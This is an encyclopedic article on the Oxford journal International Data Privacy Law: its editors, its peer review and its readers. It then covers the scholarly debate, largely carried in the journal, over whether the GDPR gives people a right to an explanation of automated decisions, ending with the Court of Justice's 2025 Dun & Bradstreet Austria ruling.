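# International Data Privacy Law: Oxford's Journal on Data Protection and AI

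## The journal, its editors and readers, and the law it covers

International Data Privacy Law (IDPL) is a peer-reviewed journal on data protection law, which governs what organisations may do with information about people. Oxford University Press announced it in 2010 and has published it since 2011. The journal became a main venue for a dispute over whether European Union law entitles people to an explanation when a machine makes an important decision about them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in the journal in 2017 that the law did not, and other scholars replied there. The journal has since also published work on the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

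ABIE's *International data privacy law*, a catalogue entry from a Spanish library network, dates the first issue to February 2011 and lists the journal as a quarterly. In International Data Privacy Law's *Information for authors*, the editors call it the first law journal devoted solely to data protection and privacy that was also scholarly, international in outlook and double-blind peer-reviewed. The claim depends on those qualifiers, since older journals, such as Computer Law & Security Review, had published articles on privacy for years alongside many other subjects.

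The journal's scope is global and extends beyond statutes and cases. According to HeinOnline, a database of legal periodicals, the articles focus on points of law but may also deal with economics, regulatory policy and "the technical architecture of privacy". In practice, the journal focuses heavily on Europe. The editors give authors model citations for the materials they will need most often, and all seven are European: four kinds of EU legislation and official papers, the judgments of the EU's highest court, and two treaties of the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation in Strasbourg. The journal also publishes work on other regions, including a 2017 article on Cape Town as a "smart city" and a 2020 special issue on health research and data protection in Africa.

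### The editors

Christopher Kuner founded the journal while he was a partner at the law firm Hunton & Williams, where he had built up the European data protection practice in Brussels. He was editor-in-chief from the first issue until 2024, according to his *About me*. For about nine of those years he was also a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. He now holds a post at the University of Copenhagen and is senior privacy counsel at another law firm, Wilson Sonsini. The journal's stated aim of joining high-level analysis to "a practical approach" fits his career in both academia and legal practice.

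His successors, Nora Ni Loideain and Orla Lynskey, share the post. The University of London's profile page *Dr Nóra Ní Loideáin* gives 2024 as the year of her appointment and lists an editorial she and Lynskey wrote for that year's May issue, "Entering the next phase", so the handover had very probably happened by then. Both had already worked with Kuner and three others on a piece about EU data protection law and national surveillance, which opened the journal's first issue of 2018.

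Ni Loideain directs the Information Law and Policy Centre at the university's Institute of Advanced Legal Studies. She works on state surveillance, specifically police use of facial recognition, the bulk retention of communications data, and how far European human rights law allows either. Lynskey holds the chair of law and technology at University College London. A 2024 speaker's biography from the European Data Protection Supervisor, *Orla Lynskey*, describes her recent work on the law of synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and her critique of the idea that EU data protection can be "complete and effective".

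In November 2025 the home page of International Data Privacy Law listed Jef Ausloos, Luca Belli, Edward Dove and Elif Küzeci as editors beneath the editors-in-chief. The University of London's profile of Ni Loideain, which includes an appointment she received in 2026, still lists her as joint editor-in-chief.

### How a piece gets in

The editors first screen each submission and may reject it if it falls outside the journal's scope, breaks the formatting rules or seems unsuitable for some other reason. They send the rest to an outside reviewer. Review is double-blind, so the author and reviewer are not told each other's identity. Reviewers advise on originality and merit, but the editors alone decide, and authors cannot appeal. In exceptional cases, when the editors cannot find an outside reviewer, they may review a paper themselves.

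Full articles may run to 10,000 words, and "Comment and Analysis" pieces, which cover a single judgment, new statute, policy development or book, may run to 5,000. Both limits include footnotes, and editors can allow more length in exceptional cases. Every piece needs a link to law. The editors welcome interdisciplinary work with a strong legal component, but they will not take pure computer science, economics or sociology that a lawyer could not follow. For example, an article on automated decisions that explains how to extract an explanation from a machine-learning model must also address a legal question about who is owed one.

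Authors must also declare shareholdings, consultancies, speakers' fees and grants from any organisation with an interest in their topic. The rule has some practical effect because scholars in this field often advise companies on the law they write about, as Kuner has done.

Reading the journal online requires a subscription, but the editors make at least one article in each issue free, and authors can choose an open-access licence. The editors generally let authors post drafts on public repositories before submission, so a paper may circulate for months before the journal publishes it. HeinOnline also carries the full text, with a three-year delay.

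### Readers and citations

The editors write in International Data Privacy Law that the journal has subscribers around the world, from law firms, businesses and central banks to data protection authorities, the libraries of universities and single readers. The data protection authorities are the most important of these, because they are the public bodies that enforce this law. But the list appears in a passage meant to persuade authors to submit, and it doesn't include a circulation figure, the number of subscribers or any of their names. It is evidence that each kind of subscriber exists, but not of how many there are or whether they read the journal.

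A Slovenian library record, COBISS's *International data privacy law*, offers a little independent support. It shows that members of the country's central judicial library can open the journal's full text. Because the journal comes as part of an Oxford package of law journals, the record shows that people in the justice system have access to it, but not that anyone asked for IDPL in particular.

X-MOL, a site that aggregates journal listings, lists an impact factor of 2.6 for IDPL without giving the year. An impact factor is the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles, normally those from the previous two years, receive in a given year. Because impact factors change from year to year, an undated one is only a rough indication.

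Rankless' *International Data Privacy Law* (2025), which uses the open bibliographic database OpenAlex, counts 328 papers and about 2,700 citations since the journal began, or roughly eight citations a paper. Rankless warns that its records are incomplete, and the average also hides wide variation, because citations tend to be concentrated in a few articles. Its list of the journal's "most active" scholars begins with Mittelstadt, Wachter and Floridi, who wrote the 2017 article together. Rankless assigns 189 of the papers to privacy, security and data protection, 122 to European criminal justice and data protection, and 79 to digitalisation and regulation, with some papers in more than one category.

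### What the GDPR requires

When the first issue appeared, the main EU law on the subject was the Data Protection Directive of 1995. A directive sets goals that each member state writes into its own statutes, and the results differed from country to country. In January 2012 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a regulation, which applies directly and in the same words throughout the EU. The EU adopted the resulting General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. The journal's early volumes coincided with the drafting of the GDPR, which its contributors later debated.

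The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, has most of the duties. A controller needs a lawful ground for using personal data, such as consent, a contract or a legal obligation. It may collect only what its purpose requires, and it must keep the data accurate and secure. Data subjects have the right to see their data, to have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, to have the data erased. The law also applies to controllers outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. National authorities enforce the law and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching data subjects' rights.

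Four of its 99 articles matter for the dispute over explanations. A loan application shows how they fit together.

When a woman enters her details in a loan application on a bank's website, Article 13 requires the bank to tell her who it is, why it wants her data, on what legal ground, who else will receive the data and how long it will keep them. If the bank will use the data to make an automated decision about her, it must also say so, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing for her.

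The bank then obtains her credit history from an agency. Article 14 covers data that a controller gets from somewhere other than the data subject. It imposes the same duty to disclose automated decisions, in the same words, but with different timing. The bank must inform her within a reasonable period of at most a month, or earlier if it contacts her or passes the data on before then. It need not do so if she already has the information, or if telling her would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

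Article 15, the right of access, lets her ask the bank at any time whether it holds data about her. If it does, she can get a copy of the data and an account of how the bank uses them, normally within a month. The account again includes "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Her right to a copy must not damage the rights and freedoms of others, which can include a company's right to protect its trade secrets.

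The same phrase appears in Articles 13, 14 and 15, but what the bank can tell her depends on which article applies. The notices under Articles 13 and 14 will usually reach her before the bank has decided anything, when it can describe how its system works in general but has no result to explain. She can make a request under Article 15 after the refusal, when there is a result to explain.

Article 22 gives the data subject a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. If a loan officer really weighs the software's output and can depart from it, the decision is not solely automated and the article does not apply. It also does not apply to trivial decisions, even if they are fully automated. Lawyers long disagreed over whether a person had to invoke this right. In December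 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled the point in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that Article 22 is in principle a prohibition, so a person does not have to invoke it to be protected.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A controller may take such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the data subject has given explicit consent. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. A controller that relies on contract or consent must provide the safeguards itself, and Article 22(3) requires it to let the data subject at least obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision is based on sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion.

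These safeguards do not include an explanation, which appears instead in recital 71, one of the 173 numbered statements that precede the articles. The recital's example of such a decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which closely matches the case of the woman with the loan. It repeats the safeguards of human intervention, a hearing and a challenge, and adds that the data subject should receive specific information and be able "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". It also calls for sound statistical methods and for measures against error and discrimination.

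Recitals are not binding because their purpose is to state the reasons for an act, as the EU treaties require the legislature to do. Under the EU institutions' own drafting guide, recitals should not contain rules, but recital 71 largely departs from this advice. The Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989) that a recital may help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be one, and in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from the provisions of an act. A data subject therefore cannot win a case on recital 71 alone, but she can use it to argue for a generous reading of a binding provision, most obviously the right to contest a decision in Article 22 or the requirement of "meaningful information" in Article 15.

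## The 2017 case against a right to explanation in the GDPR

In June 2016, two months after the EU adopted the GDPR, two Oxford researchers wrote a short paper for machine-learning specialists on what the new law would require of them. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, said that the law would "effectively create" a right for people to ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Their legal argument took about a paragraph. Articles 13 and 14 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 22 requires safeguards for people subject to automated decisions. They argued that together these provisions raise the question of what it takes to explain a decision. They thought an explanation should at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. People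 could then ask which features mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to someone from a minority. Both questions are about the model as a whole, although the right they described was about individual decisions.

Others soon repeated the claim with less caution. In October 2016 the Science and Technology Committee, a committee of British MPs, stated in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* that the GDPR "will create" the right. Its sentence followed Goodman and Flaxman's almost word for word but left out "effectively". On the same day, Quartz reported in *The UK could become a leader in AI ethics* that such provisions were "already enshrined in law" and credited academics at the Oxford Internet Institute, where Goodman worked.

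The rebuttal, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, came from the same institute. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi posted a draft in January 2017, and IDPL published the finished article that June. They argued that the GDPR gives people a narrower "right to be informed", which entitles them to learn that a controller uses automated decisions and how its system works in general.

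### System or decision, before or after

The article begins with what people might mean by an explanation. It could cover how a system works, including the kinds of data it uses, its rules or decision tree, its purpose and its likely consequences, which the article calls "system functionality". Or it could cover one specific decision, including which of a person's data the system used, how much weight each item had and the reasons for the result. The article also distinguishes explanations a controller gives before a decision (ex ante) from those it gives afterward (ex post).

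A small scorecard with invented numbers shows how the two distinctions interact. Suppose the bank in the earlier loan example lends to anyone who scores at least 60 and awards points as follows.

| What the bank counts | Rule | The applicant's data | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | 2 points per £1,000 | £30,000 | +60 |
| Time in current job | 5 points per full year | 3 years | +15 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | minus 15 points each | 2 | −30 |
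| **Total** | | | **45** |

Before the bank scores the woman's application, it can tell her that it looks at income, time in her job and missed payments, and that a low score means a refusal. It can't tell her why she scored 45, because she has no score yet. Once it has refused her, it can repeat the general account and also tell her that she fell 15 points short and that her two missed payments lowered her score by 30.

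Wachter and colleagues acknowledge an exception. If a model is simple and the controller discloses all of it, people can in principle predict their own results. The woman could calculate her own score if the bank published its scorecard and she knew what its records held about her, such as how many missed payments the credit agency had logged. A complex statistical model has no scorecard she could work from.

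Goodman and Flaxman had announced a right to an explanation of a specific decision after it was made. Wachter and colleagues looked for this right in three places in the GDPR.

### The safeguards in Article 22

Article 22(3) was the natural place to look for a right to explanation, but its list of safeguards doesn't include an explanation. Only recital 71, which is not binding, mentions one. Wachter and colleagues agreed that the recital describes the kind of explanation people were hoping for. But they thought the minimum safeguards in Article 22(3) were unambiguous, so the recital had nothing to clarify.

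They accused Goodman and Flaxman of conflating the recital with the binding articles. The charge is a little unfair to the 2016 paper, which cites recital 71 in its passage on discrimination and notes that the preamble is not law. But without the recital, the paper could not have cited any text in the GDPR that mentions an explanation of a decision.

Wachter and colleagues also argued from the rule of law that, because controllers face large fines for breaching people's rights, the law must establish a duty beyond doubt before anyone can punish them for neglecting it. This is a good reason not to fine a company that had no warning, but a weaker guide to what Article 22(3) means, because the article requires "suitable measures" and introduces its list with the words "at least". Wachter and colleagues accepted that a court might one day read an explanation into those measures.

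Their strongest evidence on this point is the drafting history. The European Commission's original 2012 proposal contained no right to an explanation. In November 2013 the European Parliament's civil liberties committee proposed adding one to the binding text, in what was then Article 20. Its version required the safeguards to include a right to "human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". In its December 2014 text, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, kept human intervention, the right to be heard and the right to contest in the article, but put the explanation in a recital. The three institutions then negotiated a common text, and the law adopted in 2016 followed the Council's version.

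Wachter and colleagues concluded that the legislators deliberately left the right out of the article. The omission doesn't look like an oversight, since the negotiators had a binding version in front of them. But the drafts don't record why they rejected it, and Parliament's wording was unclear. "Such assessment" seems to refer to the human review, so the clause might have entitled the woman to the reviewing loan officer's reasons but not to an explanation of the scorecard's result.

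### The notices in Articles 13 and 14

Goodman and Flaxman had relied on the duty to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues objected that the notices come before there is a decision to explain, and called this the "timeline problem".

The timing is less clear under Article 14, which allows up to a month for the notice. A bank could get the woman's credit file, refuse her the same day and send the notice with the refusal. Wachter and colleagues conceded that Article 14 "introduces some ambiguities" but did not think these changed the result, because the wording still refers to the future. The controller has to describe the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which suggests that they have not happened yet.

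They also found no link in the text between the notices and the safeguards. The notice provisions refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22, and the safeguards are in paragraph 3.

### The right of access in Article 15

The right of access was a harder case, and the article discusses it at much greater length. The woman can make her request after the refusal, so the timeline problem disappears. Wachter and colleagues admitted that a right to the reasons for a specific decision looks plausible here at first glance, but they rejected it for two kinds of reason.

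The first kind comes from the wording. Article 15 repeats the phrases used in Articles 13 and 14, and the authors argued that the same words should require the same information. If "logic involved" meant the reasons for a past decision, it would not fit well with "envisaged consequences" in the same sentence. The German version refers to the effects that the controller intends, which also suggests a description of the system and its purpose. Recital 71 mentions "an explanation of the decision reached", so the drafters could have used that phrase in Article 15 if they had meant it. Even so, the authors wrote that one "cannot be certain" on the wording alone.

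They therefore looked at the 1995 directive, which already gave people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in automated decisions. Member states had had more than twenty years to interpret that right. In France and the United Kingdom, controllers had to disclose the factors behind a decision but not the exact weight of each. The woman with the loan would have learned that missed payments counted against her, but not that each one lowered her score by 15 points.

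Wachter and colleagues found a neater argument in German law. It gave people who received an unfavourable automated decision a right to the main reasons for it, and separately extended the right of access to the "logical structure" of the processing. They argued that German legislators would not have needed the first right if access already included the reasons for a decision. They also cited a 2014 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the credit agency SCHUFA keep secret its scoring formula and the weights and comparison groups behind it.

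This record is thinner than the article's confident title suggests. Few courts had considered the question. The German judges did not rule on the "logic involved", because they found that a human had made the decision and SCHUFA had only prepared the evidence. In Austria, the data protection commission had even indicated in 2007 that people could learn the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets, though it was discussing a request that the applicant had not properly made. National authorities had usually told people little, but that doesn't establish that "logic involved" could never require more. The GDPR was also a new law, and it added the word "meaningful" to the phrase.

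Wachter and colleagues thought the GDPR's wording was, if anything, narrower than the directive's. The directive referred broadly to the logic involved in processing a person's data, while the GDPR ties the logic to the existence and expected effects of automated decision-making. They based their "right to be informed" on this reading.

### Limits on any future right

Wachter and colleagues argued that even if a court found a right to explanation, the right would apply to few people, because both Article 15's duty to describe the logic and the safeguards in Article 22(3) depend on the GDPR's narrow definition of an automated decision.

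The word "solely" worried them most. It was unclear whether a bank's refusal of a loan would count as solely automated if a loan officer glanced at the score of 45 and signed the refusal. The German commentator Mario Martini thought that software which merely prepares or assists a decision falls outside Article 22. Lee Bygrave, writing about the directive, argued that a decision should count as automated if nobody actively assesses the machine's result before making it official. On Martini's reading, a controller could avoid the duties by adding a person who always approves the computer's result. Parliament had tried to prevent this in 2013 by covering decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final law left out "predominantly".

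The decision must also have legal or "similarly significant" effects. Nobody has a legal right to a loan, so a refusal would usually have to qualify as similarly significant. Recital 71 helps the woman because it gives refused online credit as an example, but its only other example is online recruitment. Beyond these two cases, the authors couldn't tell whether significance depended on an external standard or on the person's own circumstances, which can make the same refusal much more harmful to one applicant than to another.

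Trade secrets would narrow the right further. Under Recital 63, a controller should not use them to refuse all information, but Wachter and colleagues thought, based on past practice, that a company could withhold the weights and give a general description. If the right came from Article 22(3), it would cover only decisions made under a contract or with consent. For decisions that a national law authorises, the safeguards would depend on that law.

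They also asked whether Article 22 was a ban or only a right to object. The directive had the same ambiguity. Eight member states, including Germany and the Netherlands, had implemented its rule as a ban, while British law let people ask a company not to make automated decisions about them. If Article 22 were only a right to object, a controller with no contract, consent or legal authority could keep making automated decisions until somebody objected, and the safeguards in Article 22(3) would never apply to those decisions. To object, people would first have to find out that a machine was deciding about them. The authors considered both readings viable and urged legislators to choose the ban, the reading the Court of Justice adopted in 2023.

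### What the authors wanted instead

The article called the missing right "a critical gap in transparency and accountability" and warned that the GDPR could prove "toothless". The first of its eight recommendations was to write a right to explanation into Article 22(3), or to have member states add one in their own laws. It suggested that a controller might disclose the feature weights, the decision tree and the general logic of the system. It also cautioned that allowing only methods humans can interpret might hold back useful technology, a risk it said legislators should take seriously.

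Most of the other recommendations address the gaps they had found. They wanted legislators to state what Article 15 requires, close the loophole around "solely", define significant effects, clarify when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract, and make Article 22 an explicit ban. To deal with trade secrets, they proposed that a trusted third party examine systems on the public's behalf. This could be a data protection authority with wider powers or a new European regulator for algorithms. They also asked for more research into which explanations are feasible and useful to different people, and into other ways of holding controllers to account.

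They also described four ways the right might arise without any change to the GDPR. Member states could legislate, or controllers could offer explanations voluntarily. The two routes they thought most plausible were through the courts. Judges might read a right to explanation into Article 22(3), because the right to contest a decision means little to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. Or they might find the right in Article 15's reference to the "logic involved". The article is not quite consistent about this last route, which it ranks among the two most plausible and then, a few paragraphs later, calls "plausible (but unlikely)".

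Wachter put the argument about contesting decisions to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in November 2017, when she gave evidence in person to its *Algorithms in decision-making* (2017) inquiry. She welcomed the right to contest but doubted that it would be very meaningful "if I do not know what I am contesting". She also told the MPs about a workaround she had just published with two colleagues.

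Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that controllers tell people what would have needed to be different for them to get another result. On the invented scorecard, the bank could tell the woman, without revealing its formula, that she would have got the loan with an income of £37,500, or with one missed payment instead of two. She could then check whether the bank had her details right, contest the refusal if it hadn't, or wait and apply again. Controllers would give these explanations whether or not a decision was solely automated or had significant effects, which would avoid the limits in Article 22. But the proposal went beyond what the GDPR required, so the woman would still have depended on the bank's goodwill or on a new law.

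In May 2018, the month the GDPR began to apply, the committee urged the British government to consider a legally enforceable right to explanation (Trendall, 2018, *Government must help citizens challenge algorithm decisions, MPs conclude*). The committee had written nineteen months earlier that the GDPR would create such a right.

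## The replies in the journal and the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling

IDPL printed two replies to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi in November 2017, five months after their article. Both argued that the GDPR gives people more than a "right to be informed".

### A right by another name

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, thought that both sides had neglected the most relevant words in the law, "meaningful information about the logic involved". They thought these words, in Articles 13 to 15, already give people a right to explanation, whatever it is called. They conceded that Article 22 alone does not give people this right.

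Selbst and Powles proposed a functional test for "meaningful". The information must make sense to the data subject, who is probably not a technical expert, and it must let her do something, such as contest the decision. At a minimum, she needs enough information to use her rights under the GDPR and human rights law. For example, a woman refused a loan should be able to judge whether she has a claim for discrimination. Selbst and Powles recognised that explanations also matter for people's autonomy, but they thought autonomy was too vague a standard to prevail over a company's concrete interest in its trade secrets. They also opposed requiring a single method of explanation, because a rule that controllers must always name the main factors might exclude neural networks that could be usefully explained in another way.

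They then challenged the distinctions in the 2017 article. Most machine-learning models are deterministic once trained, so the same data always produce the same result. A complete explanation of the system, together with a person's data, therefore explains her result. On the invented scorecard, the rules and the woman's three facts give a score of 45, and the bank has nothing further to disclose. The bank could also explain that score before it formally refused her, which weakens the distinction between explanations before and after a decision.

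Wachter and colleagues had already accepted this for simple models that a controller discloses in full. The disagreement was about partial descriptions. A bank that lists income, time in job and missed payments has described its system without explaining the 45. Selbst and Powles replied that such a list is "not much of an explanation", because the woman could do little with it except look for errors. Their reply holds only if one accepts the functional test, which they admitted was open to interpretation.

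Selbst and Powles's argument about Article 15 doesn't depend on how models work. They objected that Wachter and colleagues had taken a reading based on the timing of the notices and applied it to Article 15, where the timing is different. But in draft guidelines published in October 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, which represented the EU's data protection authorities, had taken Article 15 to imply "a more general form of oversight" and no right to an explanation of a particular decision. Selbst and Powles reported this in a footnote and answered that the two kinds of explanation are hard to separate.

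Selbst and Powles were harshest about the 2017 article's title. The article defined its "right to be informed" as a limited right to an explanation of how a system works, so the title denied something that the text partly accepted. They predicted that the defendant in the first case on these provisions would cite the title to avoid explaining anything. They thanked Wachter, among others, for comments on earlier drafts.

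### Legibility

Malgieri and Comandé (2017) wrote the second reply, *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, whose title reverses that of the 2017 paper it answers. They started from the observation that the algorithms behind mortgages and insurance prices are often both unknown and unintelligible to the people they affect. With machine learning, even the controller may not understand the algorithms.

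Legibility addresses both problems. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) reports that Malgieri and Comandé combined rights to transparency and comprehensibility in this concept. If the bank sent the woman its source code, it would be transparent, but she couldn't read the code. If it told her only that her credit history was unsatisfactory, she would understand but learn almost nothing about how the bank had used her data. A later IDPL article, Kaminski and Malgieri's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, described individual legibility as making a system understandable to a person invoking her rights, which is close to Selbst and Powles's test.

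### Doubts about the remedy

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, published in the Duke Law & Technology Review, Edwards and Veale (2017) asked whether such a right would help anyone much. They reviewed the cases that had shaped public worry about algorithms and found that the GDPR would often have done little for the people harmed. One reason was the narrow definition of an automated decision. Another was that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while algorithms typically do harm by how they classify groups. The woman could learn that missed payments lowered her score by 30 points and still not know whether the scorecard treats women worse than men.

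Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", which they compared to the meaningless consent that people routinely give online. In a follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they accepted that providing meaningful information about algorithms was more feasible than people commonly thought, but feared that this made matters worse because people would receive "an illusion of remedy".

Edwards and Veale's objection holds on any reading of Article 15. They wanted to keep individual rights, and they saw promise in explanations that focus on one person's case. But they put more hope in duties to assess a system's risks before using it, and in regulators and campaign groups that could test a whole system for accuracy and bias.

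The legal question stayed open for years, until the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) stated that the GDPR gives no general right to an explanation, but that Article 15 might require something different from the notices. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) still called the right "controversial" the month before the ruling.

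### A phone contract for €10 a month

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not afford it. (Under the Court's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it.)

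CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company appealed. Its recorded defence was trade secrecy, so Selbst and Powles's prediction does not appear to have come true. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken Article 15. The company had told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but this did not let her understand how it had reached the score. The decision became final, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcement decided the company had already done enough.

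CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit, but the profile behind the refusal showed someone who could not pay €10 a month. The court's expert thought she should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought the company should list other scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year so that she could check all this, but the list would have exposed other people's data. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

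### What the Court held

The Court answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It relied mainly on the purpose of Article 15, which for automated decisions is chiefly to help people express their view and contest the decision, as Article 22(3) allows. They cannot fully do either without understanding the reasons for the decision (paragraphs 55 and 56). Article 15 therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced (paragraph 57).

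The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (paragraph 58). A general account of credit scoring is not enough. A complex formula on its own or a detailed description of every step is also insufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59), so the formula at the centre of the expert's list would not have been enough by itself. Complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining, and the person must be able to understand which of her data it used (paragraph 61). The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but it is not binding.

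Paragraph 62 describes a practical way to comply. The Vienna court could accept as sufficient a counterfactual explanation, in which the company tells CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

In the scorecard example, the bank would have to tell the woman that it used her income, time in her job and missed payments. It could probably satisfy the judgment by adding that one fewer missed payment would have raised her score from 45 to the required 60. The table of points might also be enough because her scorecard is so simple, but a formula with hundreds of variables would not be. If the bank had instead told her that she scored 75, a figure that leaves out the missed payments, her case would resemble CK's, and paragraph 65 would require the bank to explain the difference between 75 and 45.

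Paragraphs 67 to 76 of the ruling deal with trade secrets and other people's data. If a controller thinks the information contains either of these, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The person should not be refused all information as a result. Austrian law generally excluded access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule because a member state cannot decide the result of the weighing in advance.

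The Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. Its interpretation also binds other national courts that face the same issue.

### The ruling and the 2017 article

The Court agreed with Wachter and colleagues that Articles 13, 14 and 15 belong together, but ruled against their main point by holding that Article 15 covers the result of a particular decision. It did not explain how a notice sent before any decision could also cover that result. In their 2017 article, Wachter and colleagues had acknowledged that judges might use Article 15 to cover particular decisions. They had also made the Court's argument about contesting decisions, though in connection with Article 22(3).

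The Court also gave recital 71 more weight than they had. It used the recital to interpret the vague phrase "meaningful information" in Article 15, as its older case law on recitals permits. Selbst and Powles had complained that both earlier papers ignored the recital's value as an aid to interpretation. However, the Court paraphrased the recital a little freely. In paragraph 57, it changed "should" to "must" and left out the words "after such assessment", which may refer to a human review.

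Nobody rebutted the article's evidence from the drafting history, which is that negotiators rejected Parliament's explanation clause. Selbst and Powles called this history inconclusive, because negotiators reject many proposals and might have thought that Articles 12 to 15 already covered the point. That is possible, but Selbst and Powles offered no evidence that the negotiators thought so. Neither the Court's judgment nor the Advocate General's opinion discusses the rejected clause. The Court interpreted the provision by its wording, context and purpose.

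The result for trade secrets is mixed. A company can no longer decide alone to withhold its weights, as Wachter and colleagues had expected. But the Court also endorsed the Working Party's final guidelines, under which a controller does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) concluded in his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that access will in most cases leave trade secrets intact, because people need not receive technical details they cannot understand.

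The right still applies only to automated decisions as Article 22 defines them, so the limits that worried Wachter and colleagues in 2017 remain.

### What remains open

How much detail a controller must give remains unsettled. Richard de la Tour wanted it to disclose its criteria and their weighting, with enough information for the person to check that the method led to the result. The Court's answer included neither requirement, so it is unclear whether the bank must tell the woman that each missed payment lowers her score by 15 points. If it gives her the counterfactual along with her score and the pass mark, she can at least work out that one fewer missed payment would raise her score by 15 points or more.

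Complex models pose a harder problem because nobody can read them directly. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) describes how developers often build a simpler explanation afterwards that approximates the model. The explanation's "fidelity" is the share of cases in which it predicts the same result as the model, and for explanations of this kind it stays below one. If fidelity were 0.95, the explanation would predict a different result from the model in one case in twenty, and the person receiving it could not tell whether hers was such a case. Fidelity can also vary with age or gender, so some groups may get worse explanations than others. An approximation therefore probably cannot always describe the principles "actually applied".

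Counterfactuals avoid part of this difficulty, because the controller can run the altered data through the real model and see whether the result changes. But a decision usually has several counterfactuals. The woman would also have got her loan if she had been in her job three years longer, and a bank that preferred not to discuss missed payments could tell her only that. The Court did not say how a controller should choose among them. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, writes that the judgment "arguably confirmed" the right, then asks how to put it into practice.

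CK's experience partly supports Edwards and Veale. More than five years after a final decision in her favour, she had a ruling on what the law required but still needed the Vienna court to apply it. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a €10 phone contract. But her use of an individual right did reveal the contradiction in her credit data.

### The journal's part in the ruling

In footnote 20 of his opinion, Advocate General Richard de la Tour lists nine publications on "meaningful information about the logic involved", three of which appeared in IDPL: the 2017 article by Wachter and colleagues, the reply by Selbst and Powles, and the later article by Kaminski and Malgieri. He welcomes the diversity of their positions without choosing between them.

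In later notes, Richard de la Tour cites Selbst and Powles for the view that the phrase "must therefore be understood functionally", and again for the point that controllers need not send people information only experts could follow. He cites Malgieri and Comandé on the two senses of "meaningful", comprehensible and significant, and on the unintelligibility of algorithms. But in the note to the key sentence, which finds a genuine right to an explanation in Article 15, he cites a 2021 book chapter by Cabral and a 2019 article by Brkan, neither in IDPL. He also agreed in essence with another Advocate General, Pikamäe, who had used the Working Party's guidelines to reach a similar reading in the SCHUFA case.

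The judgment cites legislation, the Court's own case law, the guidelines and the opinion, but no scholarship. The clearest link between the journal and the judgment is on a minor point. In paragraph 41, the Court treats the different senses of "meaningful" across the EU's languages as complementary. This follows point 65 of the opinion, which cites Malgieri and Comandé. The Court's argument from purpose resembles Selbst and Powles's functional test, but the Court cites its SCHUFA judgment for that argument, not the passage of the opinion that credits Selbst and Powles.

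The counterfactual explanation in paragraph 62 cannot be traced in the same way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed the method in 2017, in a paper that IDPL did not publish. The opinion neither cites that paper nor mentions the method, and the Court gives no source. The Vienna court's question about how each variable influenced the score could have prompted the same idea. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had offered counterfactual explanations as a voluntary step, but a national court may now accept them as compliance with the GDPR.

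## Other articles on automated decisions and the EU AI Act, and who has used them

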